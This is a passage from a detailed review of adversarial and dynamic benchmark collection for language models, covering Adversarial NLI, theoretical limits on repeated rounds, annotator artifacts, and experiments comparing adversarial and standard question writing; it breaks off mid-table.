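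Bowman and Dahl also object that the method rewards models for being different from the adversary. Suppose a third model, C, fails 150 of the 1,000 items and is no more likely to fail the items A failed than any others. On the test built from A's errors, C will fail about 15 of the 100 items and score about 85%. This beats B's 60%, although C makes 50% more errors than B on the full set. Bowman and Dahl suggest that a developer could exploit this by training a new model only on text that the adversary never saw, so that its mistakes are less likely to coincide with the adversary's. They cite no case of anyone doing so, but a model with an unusual design could gain the same advantage by accident.

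They do see a use for occasional adversarial competitions alongside frequent tests on an ordinary benchmark. Organisers would compare how hard it is to collect valid examples that fool each system. Writers would attack A and B separately, and because the two systems fail equally often, equally skilled writers should need about the same number of attempts against each. The comparison would be fair only if the writers, passages and limits on tries were the same for every system, which was not the case across the rounds of Adversarial NLI. A competition would also miss any error that no writer thought to test for.

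Bowman makes a similar argument in a later talk. He calls the method "unfixably broken" for benchmark test sets, but promising for training data, for analysing a model's behaviour and for comparing the robustness of a known set of models. He suggests using adversarial examples to learn which phenomena deserve study, then hiring careful workers to write a representative sample of them. He also suggests replacing the adversary model with unqualified people, as the reading test QuALITY did. Questions would then be hard because they require careful work, regardless of which model researchers test.

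### How Kiela and colleagues reply

Kiela and colleagues list many of these objections and accept several. They agree that adversarial collection may produce unnatural text and examples that depend too heavily on the model under attack. They also say that improved models might forget what they learned in earlier rounds.

Their advice to keep testing on every earlier round is meant to prevent this, much as software developers keep old tests when they write new ones. Keeping the earlier rounds protects skills that some earlier adversary lacked, but not skills that every adversary had from the start, because no round tests those.

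Their proposal to mix in ordinary data addresses that gap more directly. They write that an evaluation would ideally combine adversarial examples with naturally occurring ones, to capture the worst case and the average case. For sentiment analysis, they gave writers real review sentences to edit, which produced more varied language than asking for new sentences. With enough ordinary data in the test, much of Bowman and Dahl's complaint about coverage no longer applies, though the ordinary part has the gaps that adversarial collection was meant to fill.

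Kiela and colleagues suggest attacking several models of different designs, so that the test does not depend on one model. In the earlier illustration, pooling the errors of A and B gives 160 items. Each model fails 100 of them, so both score 37.5% and the test is fair to both. Model C, which fails about 15% of any items chosen without regard to it, still scores about 85% and ranks first. Kiela and colleagues concede that they cannot account for models that do not exist yet. They assume that a varied group of current models is a reasonable stand-in, provided that the models are already fairly good at the task. They also note that results on Adversarial NLI did not differ dramatically between models, and infer that the problem was not yet serious.

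Their most ambitious reply is that, as long as the evaluation includes earlier rounds, "any model biases will be fixed in the limit by annotators exploiting vulnerabilities". They are claiming both that annotators will keep finding whatever is wrong and that retraining will keep repairing it.

### A mathematical model of repeated rounds

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, examined the second part by assuming the first. In their model, D stands for all the inputs that matter, each with a weight. Collection begins with D₀, the result of standard collection, which may give little or no weight to some important kinds of input. Each round has three steps:

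1. Model builders train a model on the current data. Its error rate there is at most ε (epsilon), a small number that stays the same from round to round.
2. Annotators return a sample of the model's errors on D, with every kind of error in its true proportion.
3. The organisers mix these errors with D₀ and with all earlier batches of errors, which gives the data for the next round.

The final output for each input is the models' majority vote. The goal is an error rate on D well below ε, because the inputs that matter most in practice may be among the small fraction that an ordinary model gets wrong.

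Shirali and colleagues deliberately chose assumptions that favour the procedure, because a failure under them is more informative. They assume that the annotators have no blind spots, the builders always succeed, data are unlimited and a perfect model exists. They also assume that the organisers keep every old round, as Kiela and colleagues advise.

If ε is zero, the method works as its supporters hope. Each new model is right on everything in its data, including every input its predecessors got wrong, so no two models fail on the same input. With three models, at most one is wrong on any input, so the majority is always right.

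With ε at 1% and D₀ matching D, the result is slightly weaker. The first model fails on at most 1% of inputs. Half of the second model's data consists of the first model's errors, so the second model can fail on at most 2% of those without exceeding its overall limit of 1%. The two models therefore share errors on at most 2% of 1% of inputs, or 0.02%. The third model's data has three equal parts, so by the same reasoning it shares errors with the first model on at most 0.03% of inputs and with the second on at most 0.06%. The vote is wrong only where at least two models are wrong, so its error rate is at most the sum of these limits, which is 0.11%, or 11ε² in general.

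The guarantee also holds when a benchmark's original data missed something. Shirali and colleagues measure the gap between D₀ and D by d, the largest difference between them in how often any two candidate models disagree. The limit then becomes 11ε² + 8εd. With ε at 1% and d at 20%, the first model alone could fail on up to 21% of the inputs that matter, while the vote of three fails on at most 1.7%. This is good theoretical support for the idea that outsiders can find what a benchmark's authors left out, but it depends on annotators who find errors wherever they are.

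### Why progress can stall

Shirali and colleagues also prove that more rounds may help little. For any number of rounds, three or more, they construct a case that meets all the assumptions but in which the vote is still wrong on at least ε²/8 of the inputs.

In a small example, there are 32,000 equally important inputs and ε is 5%. Every model fails 400 of them, the same 10 each time plus 390 that no earlier model failed, and the annotators report all 400. The 10 recurring failures make up only 2.5% of each batch, so the next model can fail them again and stay within its 5% limit while answering the rest of every old batch correctly. After 40 rounds, there are so many old batches that a model can fail one of them completely without exceeding the limit, and old errors begin to return. The majority is wrong on those 10 inputs however the organisers weight the batches and the votes.

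In this example, the annotators find every error and the organisers keep all the data. The model still gets the 10 inputs wrong because each retraining tolerates a few errors and nobody gives extra weight to those that recur. The theorem covers any weighting of whole batches, but not singling out individual inputs within them, which an attentive organiser might try. Shirali and colleagues also analyse methods that update the model directly from its errors, including one that closely resembles boosting, a standard technique that gives more weight to inputs a model keeps failing. In theory, such methods reach zero error, but they are impractical because they either converge too slowly or require calculations over every possible input.

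The result proves that a bad sequence of models exists, but as Shirali and colleagues state, it does not rule out a good one. With ε at 5%, their guarantee for three rounds is an error of 2.75% and their lower limit for many rounds is about 0.03%, a factor of 88 apart. More rounds could therefore still reduce the error greatly, but there is no assurance that it will fall below the order of ε².

The theorem also counts rounds differently than usual. Its "three rounds" means three models and only two batches of adversarial examples, one fewer than Adversarial NLI collected. The guarantee applies to a vote among all the models, whereas Adversarial NLI trained a new model each time and used that one in the next round. The theorem does refute the certainty in the phrase "will be fixed in the limit".

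### Label noise and a more complicated design

The procedure works less well when some labels are wrong. Shirali and colleagues give random labels to a fraction δ of the inputs and assume that δ is larger than ε. Every model then fails on about half of the randomly labelled inputs, whatever its builders do, and these failures recur in every batch of errors. With δ at 5% and ε at 1%, their formula implies that randomly labelled inputs make up at least 38% of the data after one round. Their share stays large for a number of rounds roughly proportional to δ/ε, and models trained on such data may do badly on the correctly labelled inputs.

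This is the same effect as in the illustration with 1,000 items, except that each round now affects the next. The theory includes no validators, so it describes a worse process than the one Dynabench uses. But validators help only to the extent that they can recognise the noise. Where competent readers disagree about the right answer, asking two more may not settle it.

Shirali and colleagues then ask whether a better design could get past the ε² barrier. In their hierarchical version, organisers run a three-round benchmark and combine its models into one by vote. Annotators look for the combined model's errors, and a second three-round benchmark starts from a mixture that includes those errors. A third follows in the same way, and the three combined models then vote. The procedure takes nine rounds of model building, and organisers must run the benchmarks in sequence because separate groups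 of annotators might find the same weaknesses.

When D₀ matches D, the error of the final vote is at most 543ε³. Because the constant is so large, this hierarchical guarantee is better than the simple one only when ε is below about 2%. At ε = 1%, it lowers the limit from 0.11% to about 0.05%. At ε = 5%, the limit is 6.8%, which is worse than the error rate of an ordinary model. The true error may be much lower than these limits, but on this evidence few organisers would triple the number of rounds. Shirali and colleagues describe the design as a significant complication and doubt how far their positive results should guide practice.

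### Simulations without annotators

To see how often bad sequences arise, Shirali and colleagues simulated repeated rounds on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and on a random sample of 50,000 sentence pairs from SNLI. They first trained a model and kept only the examples it answered correctly, which ensured that a perfect solution existed. Then they trained a series of new models on those examples. After each round, they gave more weight to the examples the latest model got wrong, as a substitute for collecting new ones from annotators.

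In 100 runs on the photographs and 50 on SNLI, each lasting 20 rounds or more, the average error of the vote levelled off above zero in both cases. On the photographs, runs that started well tended to stay ahead of those that started badly.

They also checked whether the poor runs resembled their theoretical example, in which the errors that any two models share are exactly the errors of the vote. On the photographs, a score for this resemblance at round 4 had a correlation of 0.46 with the error after 25 rounds. On SNLI, the score at round 6 had a correlation of 0.68 with the final error. The vote's error rate at the same early points did not predict the final result. So the mechanism in the proof seems to occur in practice, although it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between runs on the photographs and just under half on SNLI.

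The models were tiny, with 40,000 parameters for the photographs and 120,000 for SNLI, and they initially got only 73% and 68% of their own training data right. Larger models may stall later or at a much lower error. More importantly, no one wrote new examples. Each simulation reweighted a fixed set, so it could test whether retraining removes known errors but not whether writers would discover new ones.

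### If the annotators have blind spots

Later theoretical writing has repeated the result more than extended it. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of cases where using a model changes the data that later models learn from, treats dynamic benchmarks as a deliberate attempt to benefit from that feedback. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems page about research in Hardt's group, restates that progress can stall after a few iterations.

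The assumption that writers find every kind of error is the one furthest from practice. Suppose that they never try 2% of the inputs that matter. The argument about three rounds still holds for the other 98%, where the error of the vote can fall to about 0.1% when ε is 1%. In the remaining 2%, the models learn only from the original data and from whatever carries over from other examples. If the vote fails on a quarter of those inputs, this adds 0.5% to its overall error rate, several times the error remaining in the other 98%, and no number of further rounds will find these failures. The writers' success rate would meanwhile keep falling, just as it would if the model were running out of errors.

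## Traces of the writers in the finished datasets

If writers overlook some kinds of input, those kinds should be missing from the datasets they wrote. Every development and test example in Adversarial NLI records a model error that a writer thought to look for. Researchers can count the kinds of error the writers found and test whether models learn the writers' habits along with the task.

### The kinds of inference that fooled the models

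The linguist who checked 500 development examples from each round for Nie and colleagues also sorted them by the kinds of inference they require. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, extended the coding to all 3,200 development examples and divided the categories into 40 types. One linguist with a decade of experience spent several hundred hours coding the examples, and assigned a type only if a person would need that kind of inference to reach the right label.

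The table gives percentages for rounds 1, 2 and 3, in that order. An example can belong to several categories.

| Kind of inference | 500 examples per round | All 3,200 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, dates and ages | 38 / 32 / 10 | 40.8 / 38.5 / 20.3 |
| Word meanings ("lexical") | 13 / 21 / 27 | 16.0 / 20.2 / 26.4 |
| Names, pronouns and other references | 13 / 20 / 18 | 24.5 / 29.4 / 27.5 |
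| Wordplay, word order and unstated implications ("tricky") | 22 / 20 / 27 | 29.5 / 29.1 / 25.6 |
| Outside facts and plausibility | 53 / 59 / 63 | 58.4 / 62.7 / 63.9 |

Nie and colleagues put number problems in round 3 at 10% in their table but 17% in their text. The figures above follow the table, whose average of 27% across the rounds fits 10% but not 17%. For lexical inference in round 3, however, the table's average fits the text's figure of 31%. The fuller coding puts number problems at 20.3%, about twice the table's figure. A random sample of 500 from the 1,200 examples would almost never differ that much from the full set, so the first sample probably had a different mix of passages, or the coding rules changed.

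Both codings show a fall in problems involving numbers and a rise in problems that depend on word meanings. They disagree about "tricky" inference, which rises in the first coding and falls slightly in the second. When a second expert recoded 200 examples, agreement with the first expert (kappa) was 0.68 for numbers but only 0.25 for tricky inference and 0.16 for outside facts and plausibility. The trend in numbers is therefore fairly reliable, but the trend in tricky inference may depend on who did the coding. In the 2022 version of the paper, Williams and colleagues report that a second expert recoded 300 examples and agreed with the first on 72% of decisions about the broad categories.

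### How the passages directed the search

Williams and colleagues suggest that the mix of errors reflects what each adversary model could do. If the first model was bad at numbers, writers would exploit that weakness, the next model would learn from their examples, and number problems would stop fooling models. The fall in number problems from about 40% to 20% seems to fit this account, but round 3 also introduced new kinds of text.

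Their breakdown by source distinguishes between the two explanations. Number problems made up 39.7% of the examples written about Wikipedia passages, 17.2% of those about news, 10.5% of those about how-to articles and 3.5% of those about fiction. The Wikipedia figure may cover round 3 alone or all three rounds, but in both cases it implies that about 40% of round 3's 200 Wikipedia examples were number problems. The shares in rounds 1 and 2, which used only Wikipedia, were 40.8% and 38.5%. With 200 examples, the round 3 estimate could be off by about seven points either way, but there is no sign of the steep fall when only Wikipedia passages are compared.

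A count that needed no expert judgement supports the same conclusion. Nie and colleagues found numbers in 72%, 73% and 42% of the contexts in the three rounds, and in 30%, 27% and 15% of the hypotheses. The writers used numbers roughly in proportion to how often numbers appeared in the contexts.

Retraining reduced number errors. If the development sets are typical of all verified errors, writers found about 7.5 number errors per 100 hypotheses in round 1 and about 2.8 on Wikipedia passages in round 3. Other errors fell at about the same rate, so number errors remained a similar share of the total. On a separate test of numerical reasoning, built with automatic rules, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 62.1% to 80.6% after training on Adversarial NLI. The models had learned something about numbers, but writers whose passages included a date could still fool them with number problems.

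Williams and colleagues infer that writers may also have been reacting to individual words in the passages. The most frequent words in the contexts include "first", "new" and "best", and those in the hypotheses include near-opposites such as "last", "old" and "least". Replacing a word with its opposite is a quick way to write a contradiction, much like the shortcuts that crowd workers had used for SNLI.

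The adversary's influence is easier to see in rounds 1 and 2, because their passages came from the same source. Inferences that depend on negation rose from 5.6% to 9.8% of examples, and wordplay from 2.0% to 5.7%, while changes of word order fell from 14.5% to 8.0%. With 1,000 examples per round, all three shifts are larger than chance would normally produce. They are the best evidence in the coding that a new model changed which tactics worked, although the writers also had more tries in round 2 and may not have been the same people.

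The growth in wordplay shows that paying writers to find model failures can lead them away from ordinary language. In one round 3 example, the context mentions the wrestling programme *Raw*, and the writer submitted "Raw is not an anagram of war." The label is contradiction, but the model chose entailment. This is a real error that readers would easily catch, but few users would need a language system to judge claims about anagrams.

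### Whether the authors could have foreseen these errors

Nie and colleagues call non-expert writers "remarkably creative at finding and exploiting weaknesses". The coding only partly supports the idea that this creativity took the writers beyond what experts already knew. Williams and colleagues found many counterparts to their types in earlier classifications of inference. Comparatives and conjoined noun phrases appear in a scheme from 1996, kinship and numerical reasoning in one from 2010, and negation and antonyms in one from 2018. Williams and colleagues also cite 2019 work showing that many NLI systems were very poor at numerical reasoning, the largest specific weakness in the first two rounds.

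The comparison is biased towards familiar categories, though, because experts devised them. Three researchers read examples from round 1 and merged their notes into a scheme whose top level came mostly from the original Adversarial NLI paper. Every later example had to fit that scheme, so a new kind of error would have ended up in a broad category such as "facts", which covers about a quarter of all examples and has no clear boundary.

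One example in that category starts from a news report about a motorcyclist who hit a lamppost. The hypothesis is "The Lamppost was stationary." The label is entailment, because lampposts don't move, but the model chose neutral. A benchmark author could easily have predicted that models lack some everyday knowledge, but would have been much less likely to think of testing this particular fact.

The writers therefore contributed mostly unforeseen examples of foreseeable kinds of error. These examples are useful because a researcher can learn little from a broad label like "world knowledge" about which facts a model lacks. To show that writers find whole classes of error that experts miss, the benchmark's designers would have to record their predictions before collection began and have someone else compare them with the results. Neither paper reports doing this.

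### Labels that experts dispute

The recoding of the full development sets also raises more doubt about the labels. The expert disagreed with 3.3%, 2.5% and 2.2% of the labels in the three rounds, and thought that more than one label was reasonable for 2.8%, 4.0% and 7.6%. If the two groups do not overlap, nearly one label in ten in round 3 is open to challenge, compared with the 3% to 4% flagged in the first coding.

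In one case, the expert disagreed outright with the label "neutral". The context explains how to limbo and mentions that people traditionally used a broom as the pole, and the hypothesis is "limbo is a type of dance". Most readers who have seen a limbo would agree with the expert.

A separate tag marks examples that depend on opinion, and its share grew from 3.1% to 6.5% to 10.8%. In one example, the passage describes *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* as a comic science fiction film, and the writer's hypothesis is that the film is humorous. The label is neutral, presumably because a comedy can fail to be funny. The model predicted entailment, which is at least as natural an answer.

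The increase in the share of opinion examples is what one would expect if disputed labels persist after retraining while genuine errors become harder to find. Fiction, courtroom speech and advice may also leave more room for opinion than encyclopedia entries do, but the share had already doubled in round 2, when all the passages still came from Wikipedia, so the new texts cannot be the whole explanation.

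Expert judgments are not a reliable standard either. On the 200 examples that two experts coded, their kappa was 0.19 for ambiguity and slightly below zero for wrong labels, so they agreed about which labels were wrong no more often than chance would predict. Both rarely used the "wrong label" tag, so a few cases could change that figure considerably. The coding is better evidence that disputable labels became more common than it is of their exact rate.

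### Models that learn the writer

A model may pick up subtler patterns than those experts can name when coding by hand, such as a writer's favourite phrases and the labels that go with them. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested for this in three datasets collected by standard methods: MNLI, the science quiz OpenBookQA and the everyday-knowledge quiz CommonsenseQA. A few crowd workers had written most of the examples in each dataset, and one person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA.

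In the first experiment, a BERT model received the writer's identity along with each example. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, although the CommonsenseQA gain could be due to chance. Knowing who wrote an example should help only if writers differ in ways that hint at the answer.

A model in normal use isn't given the writer's name, so they next checked whether it could recognise writers from the text. They trained BERT to identify the five most productive writers in each dataset and measured its success with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many of a writer's examples the model finds with how often it is right when it attributes an example to that writer. F1 was between 0.76 and 0.91 for CommonsenseQA's top five and 0.8 for OpenBookQA's most productive writer, but below 0.5 for MNLI's top five.

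Finally, they tested models on writers who were absent from the training data. On OpenBookQA, they held out each of five groups of five minor writers in turn. Accuracy was between 12 and 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size. The largest drop came from a group that had written only about 44 questions, so that estimate is imprecise, but the drop was large for all five groups. On CommonsenseQA and MNLI, accuracy fell for some groups and rose for others.

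A low score on a new writer might only mean that this person writes hard questions. To check, Geva and colleagues moved between 10% and 30% of a productive writer's examples into the training data, and removed other examples to keep its size constant. If the questions were just hard, training on some of them should make little difference to accuracy on the rest. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the writer's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points. On MNLI it barely changed, which suggests that its writers differed mostly in how hard their examples were. MNLI had 380 writers and about 400,000 examples, so no individual's style dominated. Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write the training and test sets.

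### Writers the models had never seen

Nie and colleagues partly followed this advice. They report accuracy separately for test examples by writers who contributed nothing to the training data. They call the differences negligible and conclude that their models do not rely too much on writers' styles.

Their own results are less reassuring. The table shows accuracy on the whole test set and on the part written by held-out writers, as more rounds are added to the training data.

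| Model and training data | Whole test set | Held-out writers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: SNLI and MNLI | 19.8% | 19.9% | −0.1 |
| BERT: with round 1 | 35.0% | 34.2% | 0.8 |
| BERT: with rounds 1 and 2 | 44.6% | 43.2% | 1.4 |
| BERT: with all three rounds | 50.5% | 46.3% | 4.2 |
| RoBERTa: SNLI, MNLI and FEVER | 32.8% | 33.7% | −0.9 |
| RoBERTa: with round 1 | 35.8% | 36.8% | −1.0 |
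| RoBERTa: with rounds 1 and 2 | 43.7% | 41.4% | 2.3 |
| RoBERTa: with all three rounds | 53.7% | 49.7% | 4.0 |

Before adversarial training, neither model did worse on the held-out writers. A gap opened as the models were trained on more of the other writers' work, as expected if they were learning those writers' habits. It reached 5.1 points for a BERT model also trained on FEVER, and 3.1 points for XLNet, a language model of a different design.

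Whether these gaps exceed sampling error depends on how many examples the held-out writers contributed, which neither the paper nor the documentation released with the data states. The test set has 3,200 examples. If a tenth of them came from held-out writers, chance alone could produce a gap of about 5 points in either direction, and all but the largest of these gaps would fall within that margin. If half did, the margin would be under 2 points, and the final gaps would clearly exceed it. BERT's 4.2-point gap would exceed sampling error if held-out writers contributed more than roughly 470 examples, or 15% of the test set, and RoBERTa's 4.0-point gap would if they contributed more than roughly 500.

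This calculation treats the examples as independent. If only a handful of people wrote the held-out part, their individual quirks would make the true margin of error wider. The models were also all tested on the same examples, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement across separate tests.

A different mix of rounds in the held-out part is an unlikely explanation. The original BERT scored zero on round 1 and about 29% on each of the other rounds. If the held-out part had noticeably fewer round 1 examples than the whole set, BERT should have scored higher on it, but its scores on the two were almost identical. After training on everything, BERT scored 49.0% on round 2 and 46.1% on round 3, so even replacing every round 2 example with one from round 3 would lower its total by less than a point.

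The reported gaps also understate the difference between familiar and unfamiliar writers, because the score for the whole test set includes the unfamiliar writers' examples. BERT's real gap is 4.7 points if those examples make up a tenth of the set, and 8.4 points if they make up half.

Calling the writers' effect "negligible" therefore understates it, but most of what the models learned carried over to new writers. Training on the three rounds raised BERT's accuracy by 30.7 points on the whole set and by 26.4 on the held-out writers. For RoBERTa, the gains were 20.9 and 16.0 points. The effect is far smaller than the drops on OpenBookQA, probably because Adversarial NLI has much more data.

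### Guessing the label without the context

Testing on held-out writers can reveal the habits of individuals, but not habits that most writers share. To look for shared habits, Nie and colleagues used the hypothesis-only test that had exposed the artifacts in SNLI and MNLI. Chance accuracy on that test is about 33%.

| RoBERTa model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the context, trained on all data | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
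| Hypothesis only, trained on all data | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |
| Hypothesis only, trained on SNLI and MNLI | 33.1% | 29.4% | 32.2% |

The bottom row shows that artifacts from SNLI and MNLI do not help a model predict labels in Adversarial NLI. A model that has learned the habits of those datasets' writers does no better than chance, and slightly worse than chance in round 2. The adversary models had learned from the same two datasets, so writers could beat them with sentences in which the familiar clues pointed to the wrong label.

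The middle row shows that other clues replaced them. Once the training data include adversarial examples, a model that never sees the context scores between 9 and 16 points above chance. In a footnote, Nie and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains in how people phrase hypotheses and suggest that contradictions may contain more negation. But the clues are weaker than in earlier datasets, as the same hypothesis-only model scores 71.4% on SNLI and about 60% on MNLI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks, accurately describes Adversarial NLI as having "fewer superficial patterns" than earlier NLI datasets.

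Numbers may be one of the new clues. By Williams and colleagues' count, 46% of the round 1 examples whose labels depended on numbers were contradictions, 37% were entailments and 17% were neutral. A model could therefore do better than chance by ruling out "neutral" when a hypothesis contains a date. In round 3, examples that depended on numbers were half as common and 24% of them were neutral, so the clue would have been less useful, which fits the fall in the hypothesis-only score. This is a guess from the totals, because the linguist tagged only examples where the number mattered to the label, and a hypothesis-only model has no way to identify those examples.

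Some of the success may come from knowledge rather than artifacts. In one round 2 hypothesis, the documentary *The Disenchanted Forest* is about orangutans who try to learn to fly by building their own planes. The label is contradiction, which a sensible person could guess without reading the context.

The context adds 24 points in round 1 but only 2.6 in round 2 and 1.6 in round 3. Rounds 2 and 3 have 1,000 and 1,200 test examples, so differences that small could be chance. Nie and colleagues later released a retrained version of the full model that scored 49.3% and 45.5% on these two rounds, so retraining alone can change the result by about a point.

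The best models on Adversarial NLI could not beat a guess based only on the hypothesis, and Nie and colleagues considered whether this was because the test is very hard or because the training data are poor. They trained RoBERTa on Adversarial NLI alone, and it reached about 86% on MNLI, as high as BERT trained on nearly six times as many examples from SNLI and MNLI. They therefore ruled out poor training data and concluded that the test sets are very hard.

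A less favourable reading is that artifacts account for most of the model's correct answers. If it scores 46% without the context and 49% with it, its answers may reflect the writers' phrasing more than any reasoning about the two texts. Both readings can be true, because a test can be too hard for a model to solve by reasoning and still contain phrasing that gives away some answers. The models with and without the context could also have similar scores but get different examples right. An item-by-item comparison would show how far their correct answers overlap.

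The full model is also at a disadvantage in rounds 2 and 3 because RoBERTa was the adversary. According to the published leaderboard, ALBERT, a later relative of BERT, scored 58.6% and 53.4% on these rounds after similar training, 11 to 12 points above RoBERTa's hypothesis-only scores. ALBERT might be better than RoBERTa at guessing from the hypothesis alone, but the result suggests that using the context improves accuracy on these rounds and that RoBERTa was a poor choice for showing this.

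### Habits that begin with the instructions

Some of the writers' habits may come from the people who designed the benchmark. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) looked for the most common word pattern in the sample questions shown to the writers of 14 language datasets. On average, 72.7% of the samples followed one dominant pattern, and so did about 60% of the examples that writers then produced. For Quoref, a test of whether models can follow references through a passage, 36% of the sample questions asked for the name of a person or thing in nearly the same words, as did close to 60% of the questions in the finished dataset.

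Such matches could just mean that the task calls for questions of that form. "What is" is a common way to begin a question, and because tasks averaged only about eight samples, one or two samples can change the percentage a lot. Parmar and colleagues therefore collected new questions for two of the tasks without showing any samples, and the dominant pattern became much less common. Nobody had made that comparison for SNLI's sample caption about dogs.

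The patterns also inflated scores. On seven of the datasets, a smaller language model trained on all the data averaged 56.4 on test questions that followed the pattern and 52.4 on the rest, while a larger model averaged 54.8 and 53.4. Models trained only on patterned questions sometimes did much worse on others. On DROP, a test of arithmetic over passages in which most questions began with "how many", the score fell from 75.7 to 31.8. Training on the full data removed this gap, so the model could learn to answer the other questions if enough of them were in its training data.

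Most of the 14 datasets test question answering and none is an NLI dataset, so the percentages do not apply to Adversarial NLI. Its instructions left a small trace in the writers' explanations of the models' mistakes. The form, whose wording Nie and colleagues published with the data, asked writers why they thought the statement was "difficult for the system". Williams and colleagues counted the most frequent words in the 3,198 explanations for the development sets. "System" appears 753 times, "statement" 494 times, "think" 274 times and "difficult" 228 times, and all four words are in the form's question. "Definitely", "correct" and "incorrect", which the researchers had used to define the labels, also rank near the top.

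Explanations that echo the instructions do not prove that the instructions influenced the hypotheses, which the models receive as input. But if they did, examples from the held-out writers would not reveal it, because those writers had the same instructions, kinds of passages and bonus as everyone else. Finding such habits requires a second group of writers who work under different conditions.

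## Experiments with and without a model in the loop

Three groups of researchers have made such comparisons, keeping the task and source passages largely the same while changing whether writers faced a model or which model they faced. They compared the resulting datasets mainly by training models on them. If a model scores higher on a test after training on questions from one dataset than on the same number from another, the first dataset contains something useful that the second lacks. This measure is indirect, because questions can be poor training material and still expose real errors.

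### Trying to fool a model and succeeding

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned writers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, a 2020 language model of similar size, and the third saw no model. Each writer read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions about them and highlighted the answers in the text. The study cost about $50,000, took seven months and involved 984 crowd workers, of whom 741 wrote questions.

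All three groups worked from the same 10,000 passages and earned the same base pay of 75 cents for five questions. Writers in the adversarial groups earned another 15 cents for each question the model got wrong, which doubled their pay if it missed all five. Both adversary models were trained on 23,100 examples from Natural Questions, a dataset of queries that people typed into Google.

A simple comparison between successful adversarial questions and standard ones would mix two effects. People who are trying to fool a model may write differently, and keeping only their successes changes the data again. To separate these effects, Kaushik and colleagues built three matched datasets for each adversary model. Suppose that three of the five adversarial questions about a passage fooled BERT. That passage then contributes:

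- to the "fooling" dataset, those three questions;
- to the "random attempts" dataset, three of the five adversarial questions drawn at random, whether or not they worked;
- to the "standard" dataset, three questions from the group that saw no model.

The gap between standard questions and random attempts measures the effect of trying to fool the model, and the gap between random attempts and fooling questions measures the effect of keeping only successes. The second gap probably understates that effect, because many random attempts also succeeded. Passages in the BERT training set supplied an average of 3.3 questions each, which implies that about two thirds of the random attempts had fooled BERT.

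The table shows RoBERTa's exact-match scores after training on each dataset. An exact-match score is the percentage of questions on which the model's answer was identical to the writer's. The older adversarial tests are three sets of questions from *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020), each written to fool a different model. The outside tests are 12 existing question-answering datasets, with sources ranging from biomedical papers to school textbooks. The columns for both groups of tests average the separate scores that Kaushik and colleagues report.

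| RoBERTa's training questions | Older adversarial tests (3) | Outside tests (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| Random attempts against BERT | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| Standard, same passages | 24.3 | 43.9 |
| Fooled ELECTRA | 30.2 | 43.4 |
| Random attempts against ELECTRA | 30.6 | 45.0 |
| Standard, same passages | 25.1 | 45.6 |

RoBERTa did better on other adversarial questions when it was trained on questions that had fooled BERT than when it was trained on standard questions. Kaushik and colleagues report gains of 6.2 to 9.3 points on the three older tests in their text, although their table implies 10.2 points on one of them. Training on a random sample of attempts, whether or not they had fooled BERT, helped just as much. The gain therefore came from what people write when they are trying to fool a model, and selecting the successful attempts added nothing.

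Models trained on questions that had fooled a model scored lower on the outside tests than models trained on standard questions in 11 of 12 cases. Asking writers to fool BERT lowered the average score by 1.3 points, and keeping only the questions that fooled it lowered the average by another 4.6, so most of the loss came from the selection. The exception was DROP, a test of arithmetic over passages, whose questions were also written against a model.

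Mixing the new questions with the original training data did not remove the problem. RoBERTa averaged 46.6 on the outside tests after training on the 23,100 Natural Questions examples alone. Adding standard questions raised the average to 47.7 and adding random attempts raised it to 47.0, but adding the questions that fooled BERT lowered it to 42.2.

Wrong answers may be part of the reason. Validators checked only about a fifth of the questions, and the researchers discarded a writer's work if at least 20% of the checked examples were wrong, so a writer who made a mistake in one question out of ten would usually have stayed in. Since a writer's wrong answer looks like a model error, such mistakes would collect in the fooling datasets. One published example that fooled BERT, "What is Lothal and its ancient location?", combines two questions and has no single clear answer. The questions may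 also have been sound but unusual, and the training scores cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### How hard the questions were for other models

Questions that BERT got wrong were also hard for models that weren't used to collect them. After training on the original data only, RoBERTa answered 7.3% of them correctly and ELECTRA 7.5%. Both numbers are uncertain; most of ELECTRA's other scores in that part of the results are identical to BERT's, which suggests a copying error. If the two numbers are right, they look like strong evidence that the models share a blind spot.

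The same RoBERTa model also answered only 32.7% of the standard questions about those passages, so it was struggling with the whole collection. On the passages for the ELECTRA datasets, it answered 64.5% of the standard questions and 49.2% of the questions that had fooled ELECTRA. The gap between its scores on the two sets of standard questions (32.7% and 64.5%) is hard to explain, because a RoBERTa model trained on standard questions does about equally well on both (74.4% and 77.3%).

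People who tried to fool a model wrote questions that were only a little harder for it than standard questions. BERT correctly answered 29.6% of a random sample of the attempts to fool it and 32.5% of the standard questions about the same passages. For ELECTRA, the figures were 40.2% and 44.8%. Kaushik and colleagues had chosen passages on which the adversarial writers had succeeded at least once, which should exaggerate these gaps. Ordinary question writers would therefore have caused, without knowing it, a large share of the errors that the adversarial writers found.

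### What writers do differently against a model

The subject of the questions changed, although their difficulty changed little. Kaushik and colleagues counted the first words of the questions in the BERT development sets, which contain 1,130 questions each.

| First word | Standard | Random attempts | Fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 416 | 492 | 587 |
| Who | 220 | 182 | 159 |
| When | 148 | 103 | 50 |

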